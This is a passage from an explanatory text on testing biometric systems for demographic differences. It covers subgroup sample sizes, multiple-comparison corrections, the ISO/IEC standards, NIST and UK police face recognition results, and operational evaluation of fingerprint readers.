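| Standard error | 1.5 points | 6.9 points |

In crew A, failure rates are higher across the whole crew, so the manager should look at the reader or the conditions in the yard. In crew B, 18 people have no trouble, and the other two need a different finger, a new reference or a PIN. Replacing the reader for everyone might not help those two.

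Recalculating the rate without the worst-off members is only a diagnostic. The published figure should include the failures of the two people in crew B, who are real users.

Crew B's failures could still reflect a different kind of group effect, if yard work ruins the fingertips of a few people and leaves the rest unharmed. To test this, the tester has to compare how many people in each group are hard to match, instead of how many attempts fail. Suppose one of the 80 office workers also fails every time, which makes three hard-to-match people in all. If they were scattered at random among the 100 workers, at least two would land in the yard crew about one time in ten, which is too often to conclude that yard work is the cause. The tester could help settle the question by testing more yard workers, but not by testing the same 20 on more mornings.

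*Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) measured a lipreading program's error rate for each of 106 people. Individual rates ran from 1% to 52%, with a median of 7.3% and a mean about twice as high. Men and women had almost the same average, so sex didn't explain the spread, but the type of speaker did. The program got 6% of characters wrong for the 80 ordinary speakers and 31% for the 26 professional ones.

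One or two extreme individuals are unlikely to explain a gap that size, because the worse group had 26 people. But the professionals also did a harder task. When they read the same kind of script as the ordinary speakers, their error rate was only 8.5 to 10.5 points higher. Spontaneous speech, which the collection included only for the professionals, added another 12.7 points.

The same problem can exaggerate differences between voices. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) found that Japanese voice actors were about 23 times harder for software to tell apart than speakers reading in a neutral voice. When the comparison recordings also included whispering and falsetto, the actors were only 2.6 times harder to tell apart.

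## Comparing subgroups with enough participants

A yard crew of 20 is too small to show whether yard work makes fingerprints harder to match, and even a much larger trial can include too few outdoor workers. Suppose a tester recruits 4,000 people, of whom 5%, or 200, do manual work outdoors. If the fingerprint reader accepts all 200, the tester can rule out only a failure rate above about 1.5% for that group, at the usual 95% confidence. If the other 3,800 people also have no failures, the limit for them is about 0.08%.

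### How much a clean result proves

The 1.5% comes from the **Rule of 3**, which ISO/IEC give in their general testing standard. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* people all get through is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rule finds the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 200 people, 3/200 is 1.5%, and rates below that are still quite possible. A subgroup with a true failure rate of 1% would show no failures among 200 people in about 13% of trials.

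Once a test has recorded some failures, the **Rule of 30** is more useful. ISO/IEC also give versions of it for other margins, all at 90% confidence, and this is what they mean for a subgroup that fails 2% of the time:

| Margin around the measured rate | Failures needed | People needed from the subgroup | Random sample needed if the subgroup is 5% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 11 | 550 | 11,000 |
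| ±30% | 30 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| ±10% | 260 | 13,000 | 260,000 |

The trial of 4,000 would produce about four failures among its 200 outdoor workers, which is too few even for the first row. Testing a better reader takes more participants because failures are rarer. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the tester would need 15,000 outdoor workers to expect 30 failures.

These numbers refer to people, so extra visits by the same workers don't count toward them. When there are few failures, a tester can calculate a *Wilson interval*, a standard range for a proportion. Two failures among 200 people give a measured rate of 1% and a range of about 0.3% to 3.6%. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* found that a version of this interval adjusted for repeated attempts kept its stated reliability at every false reject rate.

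Showing that two groups differ is a separate problem. A textbook formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If one group fails 1% of the time and the other 10%, about 100 people in each group are enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 1% and 5% takes about 280 per group, and between 1% and 2% about 2,300. A subgroup of 200 can therefore reveal a tenfold increase in the failure rate, but it will usually miss a doubling from 1% to 2%.

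### Recruiting the people who don't turn up

A tester can recruit 1,500 outdoor workers directly instead of relying on a random sample to include that many. They can make up a far larger share of the participants than of the users.

The US General Services Administration (GSA) did something similar in its study of five remote identity-verification products. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* says the agency set a target of 4,000 so that five racial and ethnic groups could be equally represented, which works out at about 800 people each. GSA spent nine months recruiting them through universities, nonprofits, social media and word of mouth.

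Quotas like these distort the overall average, so a tester has to reweight it by each group's share of eventual users before using it as a forecast. Suppose a trial has five equal groups, and the system fails 20% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for the others, for an average of 12%. If the first group makes up only 2% of eventual users, the right forecast is 10.2%.

Quotas also don't control who volunteers within each group. Participants needed a state or territorial identity card, a phone with a camera, a phone plan in their own name, and a Social Security or taxpayer number (GSA). The study took 15 to 45 minutes, and participants received a $25 gift card. The requirements excluded anyone on a relative's phone plan and anyone whose only identification was a passport. Some of these people would also struggle with a real identity check, so the study probably has too few of the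 users it most needed to include.

The clearest gap is in the coverage of disabled people. GSA acknowledged that the study might not be accessible to all of them because it required photographs of a document and a face. A study that people can join only by completing the task being tested will tend to miss those who cannot complete it. The British identity card trial did better by recruiting about 750 disabled participants as a separate group.

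Even a separate group, such as disabled people, may be too broad. A blind person may have trouble lining up a camera, while someone with a hand tremor may have trouble holding it still. If 200 disabled participants include 20 blind people, and all 20 succeed, then by the Rule of 3 the failure rate for blind users could still be as high as about 15%. ISO/IEC note that adding volunteers helps only up to a point, because bias in who takes part eventually causes larger errors than chance does.

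### Choosing a trait and measuring it

ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), is the standard for this kind of comparison. It requires testers to name the traits and groups in a written plan before the test. Otherwise a tester could pick the most striking gap in the results and present it as what the test was designed to examine.

The standard explicitly covers sex, age, weight, height, skin lightness, ethnicity, gender and language. ISO/IEC also call injuries, diseases and disabilities relevant, but don't discuss them explicitly. Worn fingertips and poor cameras could both plausibly cause failures, but neither list includes occupation or phone model, so the warehouse manager would have to add the yard crew as a subgroup herself.

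Participants have to report traits such as ethnicity and gender themselves, because a tester can't measure them with an instrument. Skin tone can be measured or self-reported. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) uses it as an alternative to traditional race categories, but notes that this requires a method for sorting skin tones. GSA asked people to choose the closest of ten shades on the Monk Skin Tone scale, and called the scale imperfect. The Maryland researchers who tested selfies in the dark measured skin lightness instead.

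Self-reports cost little, but mistakes in them make groups look more alike. Suppose a system fails 2% of the time for people with lighter skin and 10% of the time for people with darker skin, and the groups are of equal size. If one person in five in each group is put in the wrong group, the measured rates become 3.6% and 8.4%, and a fivefold gap appears to be 2.3-fold.

ISO/IEC advise against judging skin tone or ethnicity from the test photograph, because a flaw in the picture can then affect both the label and the match. Their example is a lens that distorts the width of the face. Underexposure would cause the same problem for skin tone. It makes a person look darker and the picture harder to match, so the results would show a link between skin tone and matching errors even if none existed.

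Another advantage of measured traits is that the tester can fit a curve to everyone's results instead of grouping people into brackets. In the GSA study, Fatima and colleagues merged the four darkest Monk shades into one group of 576 people. If error rates were high only for the darkest shade, the merged average would hide much of the problem.

Comparing one trait at a time can also miss high failure rates among people with certain combinations of traits. Women and men could each fail 6% of the time, and so could people under and over 50, while older women and younger men fail 10% of the time and everybody else 2%. Kiosk B's failures with glasses and dark skin showed why a tester might worry about a particular pair. But testing every combination leaves few participants in each. The GSA study's five racial and ethnic groups, two genders, three age bands and three skin tone groups make 90 combinations,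 with about 44 people in each on average. Even if none of the 44 people in a group failed, the group's true failure rate could still be nearly 7%.

### When enough comparisons guarantee a finding

A tester who compares many groups is likely to find differences that don't exist. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

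The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This makes false alarms rare, but it also hides real differences. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict. The tester calculates a *p-value* for each group, meaning the probability of seeing a gap at least as large if the group were no different. She ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 5% / *m*, and flags that group and every group above it. Here is how it would work with five invented p-values:

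| Subgroup | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Flagged with no correction | Flagged by Benjamini-Hochberg | Flagged by Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard crew | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes | yes | yes |
| Over 60 | 0.018 | 0.02 | yes | yes | no |
| Left-handed | 0.035 | 0.03 | yes | no | no |
| Night shift | 0.20 | 0.04 | no | no | no |
| Women | 0.60 | 0.05 | no | no | no |

The procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves such a guarantee for groups that don't overlap. The warehouse's groups overlap because some of the yard crew are over 60, so the proof doesn't cover them.

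*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that wrongly flagging a disparity does less harm than wrongly certifying a system as fair, so it chooses the more lenient kind of guarantee for flags. That seems right for a test before deployment, where a false flag leads to a follow-up trial. The follow-up should use new participants, because if the disparity arose by chance in the original sample, retesting the same people could reproduce it.

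The choice of statistical test matters too. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) simulated two groups of 200 and a classifier that missed exactly 10% of positive cases in each. A basic bootstrap test reported a difference 10.8% of the time, about twice the usual allowance for false alarms. Only about 40 members of the second group were positive cases, so its miss rate depended on those 40 people rather than all 200, which is one reason for caution with this design. A biometric trial has the same problem when many members of a subgroup never reach a comparison. Randomly shuffling the group labels, with an adjustment for each rate's uncertainty, gave considerably better results.

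### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires

The standard applies to technology, scenario and operational evaluations. It covers recognition errors, shifts in scores and processing time, as well as failures to enrol and acquire, which a false non-match rate leaves out. A tester can therefore compare groups on those failures too.

Before the test, the plan must state which of these measures the tester will compare and what size of difference matters. It must also give the target number of participants, with reasons, and the accepted risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference. ISO/IEC recommend, but do not require, stating the expected uncertainty and the statistical tests in advance. Testers must report where their conditions differ from those of the real application, because a controlled setting may change the size of a gap.

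The reporting rules also cover the test population, the policy for setting thresholds, and the handling of exceptions. But the standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a difference is acceptable, so a vendor can follow it fully and still report a very poor result. It also doesn't explain how to find the cause of a difference.

ISO/IEC published the standard in October 2024 and registered a project to revise it on 20 January 2025. *SC 37 Business Plan 2025* (2025), from the subcommittee responsible, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 37, describes the revision as covering demographic effects from all parts of a system, "not just recognition algorithms". The subcommittee has also begun working with the ISO committee on photography, which has expertise in photographing skin. These priorities are sensible because the camera or the face detector was often the problem in the Maryland tests.

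### Five products and 3,991 people

In the GSA study, Fatima and colleagues compared 13 groups for each product: five racial and ethnic groups, two genders, three age bands and three bands of skin tone. To limit false findings, they used a method from Schuckers (2023) that gives every group the same margin.

Researchers ran a bootstrap of 1,000 rounds and recorded the largest change in any group's rejection rate in each round. They set the margin at the 97.5th percentile of these changes and called a product inequitable if any group's rate differed from the overall rate by more than this margin.

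| Product (code name) | Genuine users rejected | Range that counted as even | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | none |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | none |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin (higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | none |

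Fatima and colleagues describe two products as equitable, evidently Marmot and Badger. Hedgehog had no group outside its range either, but only because it rejected about half of all participants.

The verdict "even" is weak here because Badger could have rejected 22% of one group, 1.5 times its average rate, without being flagged. If a tester looked only at a group of 800 with Marmot's average rate, the margin would be about 2 points, compared with 4.5 points in the study. Using one margin for all groups guards well against false alarms, but the smallest groups make that margin wider for every group.

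The findings for skin tone may be broader than the table shows, because Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog also came close to their upper limits for the darkest group. Similar results for four of the five products look like a pattern, but the same 576 people tested all of them, so a few people with poor phones or worn licences could have affected every result. Dingo's two flags aren't separate evidence either, since many of the same people were presumably in both groups.

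The published results don't show which stage rejected people. In September 2024, Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* reported that GSA expected a final, peer-reviewed report in 2025 with statistics for every step. GSA doesn't appear to have published it. The copy of the paper by Fatima and colleagues in the US National Science Foundation's repository has the same figures as the 2024 preprint.

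Laboratory error rates for face matching alone are much lower. Howard (2022), in conference slides, gives a false non-match rate of 0.22% for one algorithm. Marmot's rejection rate was almost 50 times as high, but the vendors are anonymous, so nobody outside the study can tell whether any of the five products used that algorithm. Even if Marmot's matcher failed 1% of the time, matching errors would explain only about a tenth of its rejections. They could explain more, because comparing a selfie with a small portrait on a driving licence is harder than comparing two good photographs.

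Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* covers a Homeland Security test of selfie-to-document matching alone. It reports that the more effective systems performed consistently across demographic groups and phones, while many others had trouble extracting a face from the document, a problem also seen in the 2025 rally. Dingo's gap could have come from that step, from liveness detection or from an ordinary weakness in the matcher. A buyer would need to know which, because replacing the matcher won't help people whose licence photograph the software can't read.

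The study's error rates may also differ from those in real use. Participants didn't learn whether they had passed, so they couldn't try again after a rejection, as a real applicant would. That could make the rates too high. Losing the people who gave up partway probably lowered them.

### Ratios, differences and the worst-off group

Having measured each group's rate, a tester has to decide how to summarize the gap. ISO/IEC give the example of two groups with false non-match rates of 5% and 25%. The difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 5, and both are correct. Choosing between products is harder, because the summaries can rank them in different orders. These three readers are invented:

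| | Failure rate, group 1 | Failure rate, group 2 | Ratio | Difference | Worst group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader X | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points | 1% |
| Reader Y | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 5 points | 15% |
| Reader Z | 20% | 20.5% | 1.03 | 0.5 points | 20.5% |

From best to worst, the readers rank Z, Y, X by ratio; Z, X, Y by difference; and X, Y, Z by the worst group's rate. But both groups fail least often with X, so neither seems to have a reason to prefer another reader.

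Something like this happened in the GSA study. Dingo got two flags and Hedgehog none. Dingo rejected more than 21.3% of Black participants, but every group did far worse with Hedgehog, which rejected at least 44.9% of each. (Dingo's rate for Black participants can't have been that high if they made up about a fifth of the sample, because the other groups' rates would then have averaged less than Dingo's lower limit.)

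Ratios of failure rates are still useful for spotting problems that particularly affect one group. A tenfold gap at low failure rates may become a serious problem in bad light or on a cheaper camera. But these ratios are unstable when there are few failures, and a vendor can make the gap look harmless by comparing success rates instead. Reader X accepts 99.9% of one group and 99% of the other, so the ratio of its success rates is only 1.01, even though it fails ten times as often for the second group.

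With more than two groups, one option in the standard is to divide the worst rate by the *geometric mean* of all the rates, which for four groups is the fourth root of their product. Rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 8% have a geometric mean of about 1.7%, so the worst group's rate is 4.8 times as high. If any group has no failures, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio can't be calculated, a problem Howard raises in the slides. This can easily happen by luck in a group of 50.

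Another option is the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero when every group has the same rate and approaches its maximum when one group has all the failures. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure based on it after comparing two earlier ones. The first used differences and barely reflected gaps in false match rates, because those rates are so small. The second used ratios and had no upper limit, so its values were hard to interpret. The new measure met all the paper's criteria, though Howard, Laird and colleagues had written those criteria themselves. The Gini coefficient also does not depend on the overall level of failure, so rates of 10%, 10%, 10% and 80% give the same value as 1%, 1%, 1% and 8%.

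Standard deviations have a related weakness. *Sum of Group Error Differences* (2024) argues that they don't use the overall rate as a reference, so a model that does three times worse than its overall rate for some groups can be treated like one that does five times worse.

For someone deciding whether a system will work for its users, the worst group's failure rate is the most useful single figure, because some of those users can expect to experience it. However, this figure is reliable only when the groups are large. If 20 groups of 50 people all have a true failure rate of 2%, there is an 80% chance that at least one will show 6% or more. If the tester reports the number of failures and participants for every group, the buyer can see that a 6% rate represents only three failures among 50 people.

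## Estimating false matches among people who look alike

The groups compared so far were harmed when a system failed to recognize them. False matches instead harm people who are mistaken for someone else. A shop's system may match an innocent customer to a banned shoplifter, or a police search may return the photograph of someone who was never at the scene. The misidentified person may not know that a comparison took place, and can't correct the error by trying again.

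### Which strangers to compare

The false match rate depends heavily on which strangers a tester compares. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, shows results for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics. It compared good frontal photographs of men aged 20 to 35, using one threshold throughout:

| Pair of strangers | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Both born in Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |
| Both born in Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
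| One born in each country | 1 in a million or less |

Suppose a tester draws pairs at random from an equal mix of these men. A quarter of the pairs will be two Ghanaians, a quarter two Poles, and half one of each:

¼ × 1/1,550 + ¼ × 1/24,000 + ½ × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/5,800

The false match rate between two Ghanaians is almost four times the reported rate. Adding women, teenagers and pensioners lowers the reported rate further, because most random pairs then also differ in sex or age, and the algorithm easily tells such pairs apart. If a population had 50 equally large groups and false matches occurred only within groups, the rate for random pairs would be a fiftieth of the average rate within groups.

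NIST therefore compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using birthplace as a rough substitute for ancestry.

The false match rate for random pairs of people is about right when a thief tries to unlock a phone stolen from a random passer-by, but far too low when the owner's sister tries. Grother quotes Apple, which puts the chance of a false match on Face ID at about one in a million but warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

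### One threshold for everyone

The Ghanaian and Polish rates differ so much because pairs of strangers tend to get higher similarity scores in one group than in the other. Even a small shift matters, since only the highest scores produce false matches. Suppose strangers' scores in group A follow a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 8. If the threshold is 50, about one pair in 11,000 is falsely matched. With the same standard deviation, the rate is about one in 1,700 for group B if its average is 24, and one in 340 for group C if its average is 28.

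NIST says a group's false match rate can shift when a developer trains an algorithm on too few faces from that group. Unlike many false non-matches, these shifts occur even with excellent photographs. A laboratory can therefore find them without recreating a dim room or a badly placed camera, provided it compares pairs of different people who look alike.

The differences are even larger when groups are also divided by age and sex. Grother reports that the same Innovatrics algorithm, at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of one in 33,000, falsely matched one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

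*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) criticizes academic studies that give each group its own threshold, chosen so that all groups have the same false match rate, and then compare only their false non-matches. This common way of reporting results hides differences in false match rates between groups. Real systems nearly always use one threshold for everyone, so the results don't show how those systems perform for each group.

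### What a long list does to a small rate

A system that searches a list compares each face with everyone on it, so every extra person adds another chance of a false match. The **false positive identification rate (FPIR)** is the share of searches for people who are not on the list that still return somebody above the threshold. For a list of *N* people, if the comparisons are independent,

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

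The part in brackets is the chance that one comparison correctly finds no match. Raising it to the power *N* gives the chance that all *N* comparisons do.

| False match rate | 500 on the list | 10,000 on the list | 1,000,000 on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

A tenfold gap between two groups stays nearly tenfold on the shorter lists. On the longest, it shrinks to about 1.6-fold, but only because the higher rate can't go above 100%.

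NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, applies the formula to a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, the casino should expect five false alerts a day.

The number of false alerts also depends on the mix of people on the list. In another of NIST's invented examples, a list has 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in ten million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not on the list, the simple approximation *N* × FMR predicts 200 false alerts for the women and eight for the men, so 96% of the false alerts are for women, who make up a fifth of the list.

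The forecast can be wrong if false matches are not independent. Suppose the average false match rate is one in 100,000, but 1% of people cause all the false matches, each matching one stranger in 1,000. Then only 1% of searches against a list of 10,000 produce a false alert, instead of the 9.5% expected under independence, but those few people trigger a false alert almost every time they are searched.

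Some search algorithms don't make *N* separate comparisons. They may adjust each score to the rest of the list or use an index to skip most of it. With some of them, the rate of false alerts hardly rises as the list grows. NIST advises testing such algorithms directly because the formula doesn't apply to them.

### NIST's results, then and now

In 2019, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. On good application photographs, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the most false positives and people from Eastern Europe had the fewest. Women had more false positives than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

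However, several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and some very accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups.

The industry replied that large ratios can describe tiny risks. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with false match rates of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. The rate for Black women was ten times that for white men, so the rate for white men was 0.01%. The association has a point about unlocking phones. But if a shop used the same threshold to search a list of 500 similar people, the formula would give false alert rates of 39% for Black women, 12% for Black men and 5% for white men. The shop would need a much stricter threshold, and would have to choose it based on the 39% rate for Black women.

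NIST's current results come from searches of a list with 349,746 people. They cover eight groups, defined by sex and four regions of birth. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not on the list give a false alert. One algorithm then gave about 200 times as many false alerts for East Asian women as for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

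Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the list has 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to produce a false match. Dividing each group's false alert rate by its number of people on the list, as NIST does to estimate the underlying false match rate, reduces the gap to about 60-fold. A buyer with a different list should therefore not expect the same false alert rates, but can still use the results to avoid the first algorithm.

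### The test of the UK police database

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, has tested several of the face recognition systems that UK police use. Its first tests, for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, covered live cameras, searches after an event, and searches an officer starts on a phone (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the forces already knew from NIST that their algorithm was accurate, but wanted to understand how it performed in policing.

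The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) later used the same photographs to test a different algorithm, Cognitec's, which searches the Police National Database. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published on 4 December 2025, describes a technology evaluation with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. NPL searched for them in a list of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 of each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). The volunteer's own photograph was on the list in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

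With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, a search also returns candidates when the right person isn't there, and all of them are wrong. NPL therefore also measured performance at several thresholds:

| Threshold | Right person found | False alert when the person is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
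| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The overall false match rate at a threshold of 0.80 was 2.7%, but it was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The figure for Black volunteers is also misleading, because it combines 9.9% for women with 0.4% for men. At a threshold of 0.70, the rate was 71.6% for Black women and 8.4% for White men.

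A false alert in such a search mostly affects the person in the custody photograph, who may become a suspect. NPL calculated whose photographs would come up first if police searched for each group in proportion to arrests, and concluded that who police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the totals, but the same figures also show a large bias. Black women made up about 1% of arrests in the six groups but 9% of the people wrongly returned in first place at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of those wrongly returned.

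The test probably understates how often false alerts occur at a given threshold. The real database has more than 19 million custody photographs, about 100 times as many as the test list. If the mix of people stayed the same and the simple formula held, the false alert rate at a threshold of 0.80 would rise from 0.1% to about 10% for White women and from 0.4% to 33% for Black men. For Black women, a false alert would be practically certain. The real mix is surely different, and Cognitec's search may not follow the formula, so these figures indicate a risk and are not forecasts.

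The absence of false alerts at 0.90 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. By the Rule of 3, up to 5% of Black women could trigger false alerts even if none of those 60 did. NPL counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, a standard that is easier to meet in a small trial. At 0.85, the false alert rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, and NPL considered the difference too small to be significant.

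Regulators objected partly to how late they heard about the problem. The deputy head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity", according to the technology news site DIGIT.

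The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, knew of no individual case in which the bias had done harm, but attributed this to luck. It also said that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards, though it acknowledged later mitigations. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), a Home Office minister said the government had already acted on the findings. The government also plans a new national face-matching service using an algorithm from another company, Idemia, which NPL has tested too, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test.

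### The price of a stricter threshold

NIST recommends setting the threshold so that even the group with the most false positives stays within the limit. The other groups then get a stricter threshold than they need, and some of their correct matches disappear. The police test shows how this works out:

| | False alerts at 0.80 | False alerts at 0.85 | Missed at 0.80 | Missed at 0.85 | Missed at 0.90 |
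|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

Raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes most of the false alerts, while the share of missed matches rises from 1.0% to 2.6% overall. Raising it to 0.90 removes the few false alerts that remain, but the algorithm then misses 8.1% of matches overall and 17% of those for Black men, who had hardly any false alerts at 0.80. A missed match in a police search may benefit a guilty person and hurt a victim, while one at a door would lock out the rightful user.

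A separate threshold for each group would avoid this trade-off, but the system would first have to determine the unknown person's group. NIST notes that systems usually cannot do this.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

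Raising the match threshold can greatly reduce the number of suspects returned while losing few correct ones. In 1,000 searches on photographs like NPL's, half of them for people on the list, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 would cut the number of searches that return somebody from about 662 to 488. Of the 174 leads lost, 162 would be false and 12 correct, ignoring wrong candidates who appear alongside the right one. The forces could still be right about their own cases, because NPL's photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, and a blurred image from a security camera may score low even against the right person. Settling the question would require repeating the test with images from real investigations in which the right answer is known.

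### Do human reviewers catch the false alerts?

The usual defence is that the algorithm only suggests candidates and people decide. NPL says more than one officer typically examines the candidates, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the database test says all database users receive training. Reviewers can also use information the algorithm lacks, such as where a candidate was that day. Grother thinks people may do better than algorithms at telling twins apart, recognizing people they know well, and ruling someone out because of a small mark on the face.

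The evidence is less encouraging for unfamiliar faces. In a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues, cited by Grother, people reviewed lists of eight candidates from face recognition software. They correctly rejected 72% of the lists that did not contain the right person and picked somebody from the rest. In a 2018 comparison that Grother also cites, ability varied widely among forensic face examiners and other groups, although four of the groups included people with perfect scores. Selecting reviewers by tested ability therefore seems promising.

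Checking the algorithm's matches by eye is hard partly because the algorithm has already picked out the strangers who look most like the suspect. Adding a second officer helps less than multiplying the two officers' error rates would suggest, because both may well make the same mistake when two faces are very similar.

Review may also leave the relative gap between groups unchanged. If reviewers wrongly accepted 28% of false alerts in every group, the rate at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to 2.8% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.03% for White women, but the ratio would still be about 100 to one. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy depends on their own sex and race and on those of the people in the photographs, so the gap could also widen.

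Human review has failed in practice too. Police in Michigan arrested Robert Williams, and police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, after face recognition searches returned the wrong man. Two cases are too few to estimate how often reviewers miss an error, and NPL left human review out of its test. A tester could measure this by giving officers real candidate lists, including some without the right person, having them work under their normal time pressure, and counting the innocent people they select from each group.

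## Checking predictions against records from deployment

Suppose the warehouse manager bought her fingerprint reader because a trial had forecast a 2% rejection rate. In January, its log shows 38,000 uses and 760 rejections, which is 2%. This match doesn't show that the forecast was right, because the same log could come from a reader that rejects genuine workers more or less often than that.

### Setting up an operational evaluation

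ISO/IEC 19795-6, published in 2012, is the standard for testing a biometric system in its real setting with its real users. ISO/IEC marked it for revision in March 2026.

The tester first records the setup at the door, including the sensor model, the software versions, the threshold, the number of tries and the instructions users get. She then decides whether to study everyone's ordinary visits or recruit a *test crew*, people whose use of the system she controls or monitors. She knows who each crew member is and can ask some of them to try a colleague's card. But ISO/IEC warn that a specially instructed crew will probably get different results from everyone else. They also want the crew to be about as familiar with the device as the intended users.

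There are at least three ways to get error rates from a working system:

- count the acceptances and rejections directly
- log the comparison scores and calculate the rates afterwards
- save the images and run the comparisons again later

ISO/IEC expect counting rejections, reading logged scores and rerunning saved images to give different answers, because each method misses something. Someone counting rejections at a door can't tell a failed match from a jammed gate, and someone reading the scores can't tell whether the system stored or transmitted a fingerprint incorrectly. Using two methods on the same visits therefore helps. If the live system rejected a worker but the saved image matches when it is rerun, the worker's finger probably didn't cause the rejection.

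Recording can change the results. ISO/IEC advise against saving each image if doing so makes the reader noticeably slower, because people may then press differently. The tester must document any changes to the system and estimate their effect. She should also not change the threshold or the number of tries allowed, because users adapt to both.

When a device is newly installed, ISO/IEC recommend giving the crew time to get used to it, for instance two weeks, before collecting data to predict long-term performance. This makes sense for permanent staff, but a warehouse that hires hundreds of temporary workers every December will regularly have many people in their first two weeks. The tester should therefore keep the early records and report them separately.

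Even a well-run evaluation may not cover the conditions that matter. An evaluation during a mild January, for example, provides no data on performance in frost. ISO/IEC accept that a particular condition may never occur often enough in live operation to measure, and they allow laboratory-style tests to fill the gap.

### What the 2% includes

The 2% in the manager's log is a *system rejection rate*, the share of recognition transactions in which the system does not recognize the user. It is not a false reject rate, because the tester usually can't be sure who was at the door. The rejections include correct rejections of impostors, as well as rejections of genuine users who pressed the reader wrongly, which laboratory calculations often leave out.

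Suppose that guards and a camera account for every visit the 1,000 workers made that month. These numbers are invented:

| What happened | Visits |
|---|---|
| The reader accepted the worker | 37,240 |
| It rejected a worker using the right card | 500 |
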